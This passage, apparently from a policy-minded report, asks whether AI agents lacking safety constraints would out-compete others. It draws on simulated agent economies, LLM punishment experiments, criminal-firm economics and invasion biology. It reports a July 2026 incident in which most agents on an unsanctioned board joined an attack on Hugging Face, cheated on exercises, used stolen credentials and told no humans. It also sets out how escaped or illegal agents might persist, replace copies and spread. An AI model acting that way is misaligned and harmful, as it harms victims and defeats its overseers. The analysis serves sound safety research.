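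| Starting constitution | Alignment share | Successful trades | Beer produced | Beer sent to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 99% | 17,016 | 2,371 |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 92% | 15,787 | 3,412 |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 76% | 13,034 | 3,472 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 77% | 13,162 | 4,334 |

Shunning raised the alignment share but prevented productive trades. Norm enforcers made 23% less beer than altruists. They sent humans a larger share of their beer than ordinary enforcers did, but only slightly more beer in total, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pragmatic norm enforcers sent about 25% more beer than norm enforcers, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

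Sharing declined in every treatment. In the last 20 rounds, the alignment share averaged about 6% across the first three treatments. It stayed higher among pragmatic norm enforcers throughout, but fell there too. Most farms gradually weakened their commitments, made them conditional, or replaced them with advice about growth, rather than switching to pure selfishness. Refusals to trade lasted longer than sharing did, so the late populations still had the drawbacks of ostracism after losing most of its benefit.

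Random rewriting contributed to this decline along with selection. The model had a 2.5% chance of rewriting a given principle each round, so an unbroken line of farms had only an 8% chance of keeping its original sharing rule for 100 rounds. Many sharing rules would have disappeared even if sharing had not hurt a farm's chances of survival. Chassang chose the high rates of death and rewriting to make the simulations cheaper, so we can infer little about real agents from how quickly the rules disappeared. A run that handed out new farms at random would help to separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting.

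The ranking of the constitutions is more informative. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B making the decisions, the alignment shares were 17%, 25%, 27% and 34%, in the same order. In single runs with GPT-5-mini, pragmatic norm enforcers again came first and altruists last, but enforcers and norm enforcers swapped places when Chassang changed how the simulation picked principles to rewrite. The evidence that shunning helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that also shunning agents that fail to shun helps further.

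The simulated pragmatic agents were also more generous than those in Proposition 4. Their constitution required them to send humans 30% of their beer even when a partner made no commitment to share. They could not see how many agents of each type there were, so they relaxed their trading rules when the average share sent to humans fell below 40%.

### If constitutions are hard to see

Everything so far assumes that agents can read one another's rules. Developers can publish the principles they train a model on, as Anthropic does for Claude, but Chassang notes that outsiders would find it hard to check whether an agent applies them to every decision.

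A small extension of the model gives an idea of how good the checking must be. Suppose norm enforcers recognise a selfish partner with probability d and refuse to trade with it. A rare selfish agent then completes a share 1 − d of its trades and keeps all the beer, while a norm enforcer completes all of its trades and keeps 1 − s. The norm enforcer is fitter if

d > s

If agents give away half of their output, they must catch selfish partners more than half of the time. If a safety rule reduces their income by 2%, catching them 2% of the time is enough. But if 20% of the trades between norm enforcers fail because one wrongly suspects the other, the detection rate needed for the 2% rule rises from 2% to about 22%.

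Chassang suggests that agents could judge partners by their observed behavior instead of by written rules. Either way, ostracism works only while agents need one another. If production became so concentrated that one agent could grow both crops and brew the beer itself, shunning it would have no effect.

### What language models do when they can punish

The farms' constitutions required them to shun deviants. Other experiments let language models decide whether to punish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people chose between a group with fines and a group without them. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. An agent in the group that allowed sanctions could spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away.

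| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment | 18.3 | Close to none by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, at high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

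The models preferred rewards, whereas people mostly punished. But the Llama and GPT-4o groups contained no free riders, so their preference for rewards doesn't show that they would have tolerated one. The o1-mini groups had many free riders and mostly avoided the setting where agents could be fined. Models trained to reason before answering generally contributed less, and some justified free riding as maximising their own payoff. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and o3-mini at high effort played only once.

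Punishment can also fail when models use it freely. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the median model's agents bought punishment in 97% of runs. Across 11 models, those that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. The correlation doesn't prove that punishment caused the falls, since falling contributions also give agents more to punish. But the pattern is the opposite of what Fehr and Gächter found in people.

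One possible reason is that models respond too little to what the others do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a ten-round public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. People usually contribute less as such a game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Teo concludes that the models choose how to play when they recognise the kind of game, and do not revise their beliefs about the other players during it. It would be hard to deter such an agent with fines.

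Enforcers may not earn a good reputation among such agents either. In an experiment with people, participants trusted someone more if they had given up money to punish a stranger's misconduct. When *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) repeated that experiment with GPT-4o, agents without assigned personalities punished every time, but without further prompting they trusted punishers and non-punishers equally. Telling them to consider their partner's past behaviour gave punishers some of the reputational benefit that makes punishing worthwhile for people.

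When agents write their own rules, they tend to leave enforcement to an authority. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to administer. They never proposed that members give up something to punish one another. This could be sensible, since a common fund for punishment can outperform individual punishers, but only if someone runs it.

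Language-model agents can also shun one another. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents rate one another from experience and gossip, then use the ratings to decide whether to keep a connection. RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents, so it doesn't show that selfish agents would establish such a system from scratch.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had a chance to refuse, shun or report misconduct that no experimenter had designed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

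About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board took part in the attack. Among the 533 agents that were active there during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Participation was about 20% on the morning of July 11, then climbed rapidly once one agent showed that the attack could work.

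Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts seldom changed what they did. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. The investigators describe one agent that declined to take part. They ran twelve searches of the full set of transcripts, but none specifically for refusals, so other agents may also have declined.

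The 90% is not an estimate of how many AI agents in general would join an attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the same set of hacking exercises, and most never appeared on the board. Those that did had often been given impossible exercises and gone looking for a way to cheat. The exercises' designers estimate that 30–40% could not be solved as intended. OpenAI also selected most of the transcripts it gave the investigators by searching for use of the board, which left out agents that had never found it. Agents willing to shun cheats would have started as a small minority on the board, and Chassang's norm enforcers also lose when they are outnumbered. The incident therefore doesn't show how a majority of enforcers would treat a few deviants.

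It does show that agents can hold one another to rules, though these rules weren't OpenAI's. Agents on the board announced who was responsible for what, asked others to hold off, and often respected vetoes. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, and when one volunteer hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its commitment. After a case of mistaken identity, 19 agents adopted digital signatures so that others could verify who wrote each message. The investigators didn't notice any agents that benefited from others' work without contributing.

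Such cooperation among deviant agents weakens ostracism. An agent shunned by law-abiding agents would still have had hundreds of capable partners on the board. The cooperation may come partly from training, since a researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

Unlike ostracism, reporting does not require a majority, because one warning can be enough. Yet the investigators found that only three to six agents considered alerting humans to the misconduct, and none did. One thought it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no easy way to reach a human and did not look for one. Some treated the board itself as the proper authority, including an agent that found a private key and posted a call for urgent containment on the board.

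These findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the three investigators used to read the transcripts because there was far too much text to read themselves. It made errors that they did not catch for some time. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The finding that no agent reported the attack to humans is probably more reliable than the exact number of agents that considered doing so, since a warning that reached OpenAI should have left traces outside the transcripts.

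If each of n agents independently reports an attack with probability r, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If each of 700 agents has a 0.1% chance of warning humans, the chance of at least one warning is 50%. At 1% each, a warning is almost certain. Chassang therefore recommends training agents to recognise misconduct, preserve the evidence and explain it to humans, much as governments fighting insurgents rely on information from local people. OpenAI's agents would also have needed a way to report what they found.

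The calculation is too optimistic when agents are nearly identical. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. If one copy is disposed to stay silent, the others probably are too, so the silence of 700 agents is closer to two independent observations than to 700. A group of agents built on models from several developers would be more likely to include one that speaks up.

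## Why criminal enterprises stay small

Criminals are the nearest human equivalent of constraint-free agents, and few of them build large firms. By the option-set argument, they should do at least as well as lawful businesses, because they can do whatever those businesses do and can also cheat, steal and threaten. For *Disorganized Crime* (1983), Peter Reuter used police files, confiscated records and interviews with criminal informants to study bookmaking, loansharking and the numbers game, an illegal lottery, in New York. He found many small, often short-lived firms competing with one another, although many people believed that the Mafia ran these businesses. One group of sports bookmakers had tried to fix prices and failed, because it could not identify and coerce all the other bookmakers its customers might turn to.

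Reuter's essay *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (US National Institute of Justice, 1985) explains why criminal enterprises stay small. When a product is illegal, courts will not enforce contracts to supply it, police can seize the seller's assets, and everyone involved risks arrest. A criminal firm can still grow, but its costs rise faster with size than a lawful firm's do.

### Everyone who knows is a possible informer

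Police usually treat a minor offender leniently in exchange for evidence against a more important one. An employee who gets caught can therefore go free by giving evidence against the employer, and Reuter argues that this danger gives employers a reason to keep their firms small.

A criminal employer can reduce the risk from informers by telling employees very little. A heroin wholesaler might have the people who dilute the drug wait in a café every Thursday for instructions about a deal that evening. The employer can also pay for loyalty or threaten informers. But threats require hired enforcers, and because the employer will sometimes punish the wrong person, even loyal employees want extra pay for the danger. Hiring relatives is safer, but a family can supply only a limited number of employees.

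A small example shows how the risk grows. Suppose that each person who knows about an illegal business has a 2% chance per year of informing, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance that nobody informs is

0.98^n

Suppose also that each person brings in $100,000 a year, and that police seize the whole year's takings if anyone informs. Finally, suppose each worker demands $1,000 in advance for every percentage point that colleagues add to that worker's risk of prison.

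| People who know | Chance that nobody informs | Expected takings, in millions | Danger money, in millions | Left over, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | $0.82 | $0.17 | $0.65 |
| 16 | 72% | $1.16 | $0.42 | $0.74 |
| 25 | 60% | $1.51 | $0.96 | $0.55 |
| 50 | 36% | $1.82 | $3.14 | −$1.32 |
| 100 | 13% | $1.33 | $8.65 | −$7.32 |

The business would stop gaining from growth at about 50 people even without danger money, which lowers the best size to about 16. The amounts are invented, and real danger money can be much lower where penalties are light. In the mid-1970s, a clerk in a New York numbers business earned about $200 a week, compared with about $175 for a bank teller.

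Splitting into smaller groups reduces the risk. Five groups of ten that know nothing about one another would keep 82% of their takings on average, while a single group of 50 would keep 36%. In the heroin trade, importers, wholesalers and retailers similarly dealt with one another as separate businesses.

### Growing without banks, accounts or a brand

Lawful firms can grow on borrowed money because lenders can read their audited accounts and claim their property if they default. Criminals avoid keeping accounts that could become evidence. An auditor who specialized in criminal businesses, a possibility Reuter considered, would know enough to put many of them at risk and would make an ideal informant. Lenders to criminals also can't go to court to recover collateral, and the loan may be worthless once the borrower is in prison.

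Careful criminals cannot prove to lenders that they are careful. Lenders therefore charge everyone for the risk that reckless borrowers create, and the careful ones stop borrowing, just as sellers of good cars leave the used-car market in Akerlof's model. Criminal firms then have to fund most of their growth from profits, and Reuter thought this lack of outside credit was possibly the strongest influence on how illegal markets are organised. It matters little to a heroin importer, who might double the firm's capital with one successful deal, but more in the numbers game, an illegal lottery in which a firm needed reserves of perhaps six months' gross earnings in case many customers won at once.

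Advertising attracts the police as well as customers, and anyone can counterfeit a criminal brand. Customers tend to be loyal to the person they deal with, so someone who bought the business could not count on keeping them. The firm therefore often ends with its founder's career, which prison or murder may cut short.

A firm might try to escape these limits by bribing the police to shut down its competitors. Reuter thought this could work where one police force had sole authority, as in some American cities around 1950. Where several agencies can investigate, none can sell complete protection, and a firm that one agency favours becomes an obvious target for the others.

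### Cheating among criminals

Criminals also have to trust people who are willing to break rules. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta describes how they can build that trust by giving each other evidence of their own crimes. Each could then send the other to prison, so betrayal is dangerous for both. But this works best in small groups, because every additional person with such evidence is another possible informer.

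Online drug markets use a different substitute for courts. The market holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive, so buyer and seller have to trust the market's operator instead of each other. The operator can disappear with all the money, which users call an exit scam. In March 2024 the operator of Incognito Market kept its users' deposits and then threatened to publish their records unless they paid. US authorities arrested him two months later.

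Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, face the same problem. Many of them supply the software to partners who carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. In March 2024 a partner of the gang ALPHV complained that the gang had kept the whole $22 million that the American company Change Healthcare had apparently paid. ALPHV then put up a fake police notice and shut down. The previous month, police had seized servers belonging to another gang, LockBit, and found data that LockBit had promised to delete when victims paid. LockBit was back online within days.

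Software can give a criminal business many customers without many employees who could inform on it. Archetyp, a drug market that European police shut down in June 2025, had over 600,000 users and had lasted more than five years, a long time for such a market. Its number of users is evidence that Reuter's limits apply more to staff than to sales.

### Small firms in a large trade

Paoli (2002), in *The paradoxes of organized crime*, describes illegal firms as working both without the state and against it. They cannot use its courts, and they have to hide from its police. They therefore tend to stay in one city, plan for the short term and work in loose crews whose members may belong to several at once. Calderoni (2012), in *The structure of drug trafficking mafias*, cites several studies that also found small, changeable networks in the drug trade.

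Even the Colombian "cartels" of Medellín and Cali were coalitions of fairly small family firms, according to Paoli. These firms shared shipments to the United States so that no single seizure would ruin any of them, and each used colours to mark its packages. The Medellín coalition fell apart quickly after its leader, Pablo Escobar, died. After police arrested Cali's leaders, Colombia's cocaine industry had 40 medium-sized groups and 3,000 smaller ones, by one estimate.

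But the cocaine trade continued. The size of the average firm is a poor guide to how many people break the law, and in a mixed population the total is what matters. The same is true of AI agents, because thousands of small, unconnected groups could make up as large a share of the population as one organisation.

Paoli also describes how large lawful companies enter illegal markets, for example by selling some of their cigarettes through smugglers. These companies first grew large in the legal economy, where they could use courts and banks, and illegal sales are usually a minor part of their business.

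### Mafias that supply their own courts

*How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?* (Reuter and Paoli, 2020) discusses five exceptions to the rule that criminal organisations are small and short-lived: the Sicilian and American Cosa Nostras, the 'Ndrangheta of Calabria, the Chinese triads and the Japanese yakuza. All have existed for at least a century. At their peaks, the triads had more than 230,000 members and the yakuza more than 180,000, although not every triad member committed crimes.

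Mafias settle disputes and protect property where the state does not, which partly makes up for criminals' lack of access to courts. The economist Skaperdas calls protection the defining economic activity of organised crime. Demand for protection helps explain where mafias spread. Varese's *How Mafias Migrate* compares two attempts by the 'Ndrangheta to establish itself in northern Italy. It succeeded in Bardonecchia, where parts of the local economy lacked state protection, and failed in Verona.

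Mafias also have to police their own members. Thompson (2022) points out that all members of the American Cosa Nostra benefited from keeping a low profile, so each was tempted to leave the restraint to others. A member who settled a quarrel by violence suffered only part of the harm from the investigation that followed. *The Industrial Organization of the Mafia* argues that the organisation dealt with this problem by giving bosses authority over disputes and developing a system of courts. The organisation needed rules, and people to enforce them, to grow.

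Even a mafia of this size consists of many units rather than one large firm, and its leaders rarely try to control how members make money. The 'Ndrangheta's roughly 6,000 members belong to between 135 and 160 clans, or about 40 to a clan. Secrecy also affects the structure. In *Organizing Crime*, Battisti, Lavezzi and Musotto analysed links among members of the Sicilian Mafia and found that important members were not always at the centre of the network. Some had a relative there instead, which gave them access to the network without exposing them to everyone in it.

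Mafias also depend on people outside them. Catino argues in *Mafia Organizations* that mafias would be very small without the complicity of many people in the legal world. About 2% of Italian firms appear to have links with organised crime, according to *Mafias and Firms* (2024), and criminal groups use the firms they set up themselves mostly for criminal activities.

### How large are Mexico's cartels?

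Mexico's drug cartels look like a stronger counterexample, but they are separate groups, many of which fight one another. *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) estimated that 150 cartels had 175,000 members in total in 2022, which would make them the country's fifth-largest employer if they were one organization. The largest, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, had 17.9% of the total, or about 31,000 people. The ten largest had more than half, so the other 140 averaged about 600 members or fewer.

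Nobody has counted cartel members, so Prieto-Curiel and colleagues inferred their number from killings, disappearances and imprisonments, assuming that 10% of the dead and missing and 5% of the prisoners were cartel members. They fitted a model in which cartels grow by recruiting and shrink through arrests, fighting and internal instability. They got their range of 160,000 to 185,000 members by varying the assumed losses.

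Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, objects that the assumed percentages are guesses and that the same losses are consistent with different totals. A cartel population of 100,000 that recruits 1% of its size replaces as many losses as one of 50,000 that recruits 2%. This is a serious objection to the exact figure, but the error would have to be very large for the biggest cartel to be small. Even if the estimate were twice the true number, the Jalisco cartel would still have had more than 15,000 members.

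Some of the costs Reuter describes are lower in Mexico. Cartels can recruit openly, and CSIS's *The Role of Social Media in Cartel Recruitment* describes young people asking cartel-linked Facebook pages how to join. Labour is cheap too. The Jalisco cartel's lowest pay was $140 a week, according to records reportedly found where its leader was ambushed (Small Wars Journal, 2026). That was still at least 50% above Mexico's minimum wage.

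Cartels nevertheless lose many of their members. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that 285,000 people belonged to cartels at some point between 2012 and 2022, and that by the end of that period 18% of them were dead and 20% were in prison. Cartels had to recruit between 350 and 370 people a week to avoid collapse. In the model, they would keep growing until 2027 even if arrests doubled, but would shrink by 11% if recruitment halved. Rojas points out that the government could increase arrests and reduce recruitment at the same time.

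Cartels can therefore grow large where the state is weak, but size has not made them secure. Reuter and Paoli find that the Colombian and Mexican syndicates have proved fragile under aggressive law enforcement, and that almost none have clear rules about who belongs and who is in charge. Cartel members are also a small share of Mexican workers, only about three in every 1,000 by Rojas's calculation, even if the full 175,000 are counted.

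### Thieves who work for a state

In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate that North Korea was responsible for almost 90% of the year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks.

A state can remove several of the limits on criminal firms. It can pay hackers between thefts, protect them from arrest at home, and wait years for a return. These hackers also have less to gain by informing on their employer, at least while they remain in the country.

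They still have to turn stolen cryptocurrency into money they can spend. Security experts told Greig that exchanges and other companies had frozen about $3 billion, nearly half of the total, within days. The thieves moved funds through about 12,000 digital wallets, using software that sent money to a new one every 25 seconds. According to one researcher, TraderTraitor usually passes stolen money quickly to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and the launderers then bear the risk of further freezes. Even thieves who work for a government lose money because other people refuse to deal with them, but these thieves kept or sold enough to make the attack hugely profitable.

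### Which costs would fall on illegal AI agents

Reuter and Paoli studied people, so applying their work to AI agents requires inference. Some of the disadvantages they describe would also apply to AI agents, but others come from human needs and conflicting interests that copies of one agent might not have.

| Limit on criminal firms | Effect on illegal AI agents |
|---|---|
| Police can seize assets | Much the same, because agents need machines and accounts |
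| Banks and courts will not serve them | Much the same, unless a lawful front or an accomplice helps |
| Workers want wages and danger money | None for copies, though they need computing power |
| Colleagues may inform | Possibly weak among copies with the same goals |
| The firm may end with its founder | Weak if another copy can take over |

In the earlier example, the chance of betrayal grew with each added person because each decided independently. Nearly identical copies may not decide independently, as the silence of the July agents suggested, so adding copies might barely raise the risk. But copies can come to differ as they work on different tasks and keep different notes, and their operators can give them conflicting goals.

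Investigators may also not need a willing informer. If they capture a copy with its files, they can read its messages and instructions. They can also restart it thousands of times and try a different question each time, which they can't do with a human suspect who keeps silent. If it runs on an open-weight model, investigators could also send in their own copies undercover. Digital signatures, which some of the July agents adopted, would make infiltration harder until investigators seized a signing key.

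An illegal operation run by AI agents would still have to pay any human accomplices and risk being betrayed by them. Suppose it runs 1,000 copies of an agent and needs one person for every 20 copies to open accounts and pass identity checks. If each of those 50 people has a 2% chance per year of leading the police to the whole operation, it has a 36% chance of lasting a year. Without accomplices, adding copies would not create this risk. Machines, money and detection would then limit the number of agents, so checks by cloud and payment companies would matter more than they do against human gangs.

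Copying also makes losses easier to replace. A cartel that loses 200 members to arrest must find and train 200 more, whereas an agent can replace 200 lost copies from one file if it has somewhere to run them. Shutting down copies without taking their machines or freezing their accounts would therefore achieve little.

These limits apply only to illegal operations, and an agent can lack safety constraints without breaking any law. Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2 openly, on their company's own machines. A lawful business that runs such an agent can borrow, advertise, hire staff and sue its suppliers, so it would not face the limits that criminal firms do until the agent did something illegal and someone discovered it.

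## Why most introduced species fail and a few spread

When a business runs an agent lawfully, the business decides how many copies exist. Hendrycks is more worried about AIs that multiply without anyone deciding that they should, and warns that natural selection could produce AIs that "act as an invasive species" and displace humans. But most species that people carry to a new region never become invasive there, so the comparison alone gives no reason to think that an escaped agent will take over.

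### From arrival to spread

Roy, Pauchard and colleagues wrote *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (2023) for IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the world's biodiversity. It divides a biological invasion into four stages, each with a rough equivalent for AI agents.

| Stage | Species | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | People carry it outside its natural range | It gets out of its test environment or its operator's systems |
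| Introduction | It reaches the wild in a new region | It runs on machines that no developer or operator controls |
| Establishment | Its population sustains itself | Its copies replace themselves at least as fast as people shut them down |
| Spread | It expands from where it arrived | It reaches new machines and grows in number |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment but kept running on computers that OpenAI controlled, so they went no further than the first stage. To become established, each copy would have had to produce at least one successor on average (R ≥ 1).

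Ecologists define "invasive" in different ways, which is one reason published success rates vary. Some use it for any species that establishes itself and spreads substantially, while Roy and colleagues also require evidence of harm.

### The tens rule

In 1986 the ecologist Mark Williamson and a colleague, K. C. Brown, proposed what became known as the tens rule, that about a tenth of introduced species establish themselves and about a tenth of those become invasive, or one in 100 overall. Williamson later allowed each "tenth" to be anything from 5% to 20%, so the overall rate can range from one in 400 to one in 25.

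Vertebrates succeed far more often than that. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, traced all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. About half of the species that people introduced to the other continent established themselves, and about half of those spread, so roughly one introduced species in four became invasive. People had introduced only about 5% of the native species, so far more species were excluded at that stage than at either later one.

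Plants fall in between. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, tested the second step of the rule on more than 12,000 species. An average of 17% to 25% of established plants became invasive, according to *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from their US climate research centre, NE CASC. Rates ranged from 7.2% on some mainlands to 33% on tropical islands. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* cites another review that found no support for the tens rule and suggested 25% for plants and invertebrates.

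These higher figures may be overestimates. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff object that the studies contradicting the rule rely on records that omit many failed introductions. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* raises the same objection to estimates of this kind. If 10 of 20 known introductions succeeded, the success rate looks like 50%, but if another 80 failed unnoticed, the true rate is 10%. The objection is weaker for the step from establishment to spread, because people can still find an established species that hasn't spread.

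Counting too early causes an error in the other direction, because species that are scarce now may spread later. Australia has 26,242 alien plant species, of which 2,739, about a tenth, are invasive. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* cites a prediction that another 5,907 will become weeds, which would raise the share to about a third. Roy and colleagues note that a species can stay scarce for a long time and then multiply when a competitor disappears or an animal that disperses its seeds arrives.

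Roy and colleagues count more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide, with about 200 new ones a year. Studies have documented harm from more than 3,500 of them, again close to a tenth. The share ranges from 6% of alien plants to 22% of alien invertebrates, though species that nobody has studied count as harmless in these figures.

Nobody has a comparable rate for AI agents, and we can't derive one from the biological figures, but those figures do show which errors to expect in estimating it. An agent that escapes and cannot pay for a second week of computing may leave no record, so a list of known escapes would overstate the success rate. An agent that survives in small numbers may look like a failure until cheaper hardware lets it spread.

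### Why repeated introductions matter

Even if each introduction of a species is unlikely to succeed, repeated introductions make it more likely that at least one will. If each succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Likewise, an attack is more likely to be reported when many agents could each report it.

| Chance of success each time | 10 introductions | 100 introductions | 500 introductions |
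|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If each introduction has a 1% chance of success, the first success takes 100 introductions on average. Halving the rate of introductions doubles the average wait, even if an introduction will almost certainly succeed eventually.

Propagule pressure is the number of times a species is introduced together with the number of individuals released each time. *What we know and don’t know about invasive vertebrates in Europe* (Jeschke, 2011) reports that this and other measures of a species' association with humans predict invasions better than traits such as brain size or speed of reproduction. A failed introduction does not show that a species cannot spread. According to *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds in New Zealand*, people released 35 pairs of European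 starlings in Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892, and the birds apparently died out. Starlings from releases elsewhere later spread across the United States, and observers recorded the species in Oregon in 1943.

The formula assumes that every introduction has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that half of all species can never survive in a region because its winters are too cold, while each introduction of any other species has a 2% chance. The average chance is still 1%. But after 500 introductions of one randomly chosen species, the chance of success is about 50%, rather than the 99% that the formula gives, because repeated introductions don't help a species that cannot survive there.

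Introduced species differ widely in how likely they are to establish themselves, and their past invasions can help predict which ones will. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* found that in Taiwan, exotic birds that had already invaded at least two countries had a 59% chance of establishing themselves, compared with 23% for other exotic birds.

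AI agents may also fail repeatedly for the same reason, such as a shortage of poorly defended machines powerful enough to run them. If small models became good enough to run on household devices, that obstacle would disappear for all later escapes, so even a hundred earlier failures would be weak evidence about whether later ones would fail.

### Small groups and missing mates

A small population can die out even when conditions favour it. Suppose each individual leaves 1.1 successors on average, and the actual number varies at random (a Poisson distribution). A line that starts with one individual has an 82% chance of dying out. A population with ten founders dies out only if all ten lines do, and the chance of that is 0.82^10, or about 14%. With 20 founders, the chance is about 2%.

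In this calculation, each individual does equally well however many others there are. Many animals do worse in small groups because they cannot find mates, defend themselves or hunt together. *Invaders on the Wing* calls this reduced growth at low density an Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In a simple example, an animal in a population of N finds a mate with probability N / (N + 10), and each animal that does so leaves 1.5 successors. The population then changes each generation by a factor of

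1.5 · N / (N + 10)

which is 1 when N is 20. A group of ten shrinks by a quarter in the first generation and keeps shrinking, whereas a group of 100 grows by more than a third. Ten separate releases of ten animals would therefore probably all fail, though a single release of all 100 would probably succeed. Without an Allee effect, dividing the animals would make no difference to the chance that some survive.

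An AI agent needs no mate, so one copy can be enough to start a population. But some agents face an Allee effect, meaning they do worse when their numbers are small. A model too large for one household device cannot run until the agent controls several, like the 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's test. The selfish farms in Chassang's model economy also face this effect when norm enforcers limit them to trading with one another.

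The July 2026 message board reduced this disadvantage by letting scattered agents find one another and share what worked. Cutting such channels would deprive weaker agents of the help they need, though it would not stop a capable agent from copying itself.

### Resistance from residents

In 1958 the ecologist Charles Elton argued that communities with many species resist newcomers better than those with few. Residents already use most of the food and space, and some eat or infect whatever arrives. Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004) pooled experiments on this idea in *A meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* and found that competing plants and plant-eating animals greatly reduced the establishment and growth of introduced plants. They seldom kept a species out altogether, but they limited how abundant it became.

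Evidence from whole regions supports Elton's hypothesis less well. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, reviewed 371 tests of six hypotheses. Elton's had the most tests, 129, but weaker support than hypotheses about how newcomers interact with their new surroundings. Of those 129 tests, 57 measured how poorly a community resists invasion by counting its exotic species. That count can mislead, because a warm, wet region may suit many native species and many exotic ones. Experiments that vary only the resident species are better evidence of how residents affect newcomers.

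Among AI agents, the residents include lawful agents that already do the available work and are paid for it. Hendrycks accepts that such competition can restrain a dangerous AI. He argues that an agent obsessed with making paperclips would not be very fit among agents without that obsession. If the plant experiments are a guide, competitors are more likely to keep unauthorised agents scarce than to exclude them.

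One of the better-supported hypotheses in the review by Jeschke and colleagues is invasional meltdown, in which earlier invaders make it easier for later ones to survive. AI agents could also help later agents survive, because stolen passwords and hijacked machines remain useful after the agent that obtained them is gone.

### Leaving enemies behind

A species that moves to a new region may leave its predators, parasites and diseases behind. *Exotic plant invasions and the enemy release hypothesis* (Keane and Crawley, 2002) lists three conditions for this to explain a plant's success. Enemies must have limited the plant at home, enemies in the new region must harm it less than they harm native plants, and the plant must be able to grow more when it is harmed less.

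Counts of parasites and diseases fit the idea that introduced species benefit from leaving their natural enemies behind. *Introduced species and their missing parasites* (Torchin et al., 2003) compared 26 animal species in their old and new ranges. On average, a species had about 16 kinds of parasite in its old range and about seven in its new one, of which about three had come with it and four were new. *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens* (Mitchell and Power, 2003) studied 473 European plant species that had become established in the United States. On average, each species was infected by 84% fewer kinds of fungi and 24% fewer kinds of virus there than in Europe. Species that had lost more of their diseases appeared on more official lists of harmful weeds.

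A species can have fewer enemies in its new range but spread for another reason. Of the 106 tests of enemy release that Jeschke and colleagues reviewed, 75 compared infection or damage between a species' old and new ranges, or between exotic and native species. Only 22 tested whether exotic species benefit from the absence of enemies. Overall, the enemy release hypothesis had more support than Elton's hypothesis or the tens rule, but support for all six hypotheses declined over time.

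Colautti and colleagues (2004), in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, found that introduced species usually have fewer enemies than they had at home, but not reliably fewer than the native species around them. The second comparison matters more for competition, because a plant that has lost half its diseases gains no advantage over neighbours that have as few or fewer.

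Some species spread without this advantage. A North American dwarf spider, first recorded in Europe in the late 1970s, expanded its range there by more than 1,000 kilometres in under 50 years. An introduced species leaves familiar enemies behind but may be unprepared for new ones. *Prey naïveté rather than enemy release dominates the relation of an invasive spider toward a native predator* reports that the spider's inexperience with the predator mattered more than any escape from enemies.

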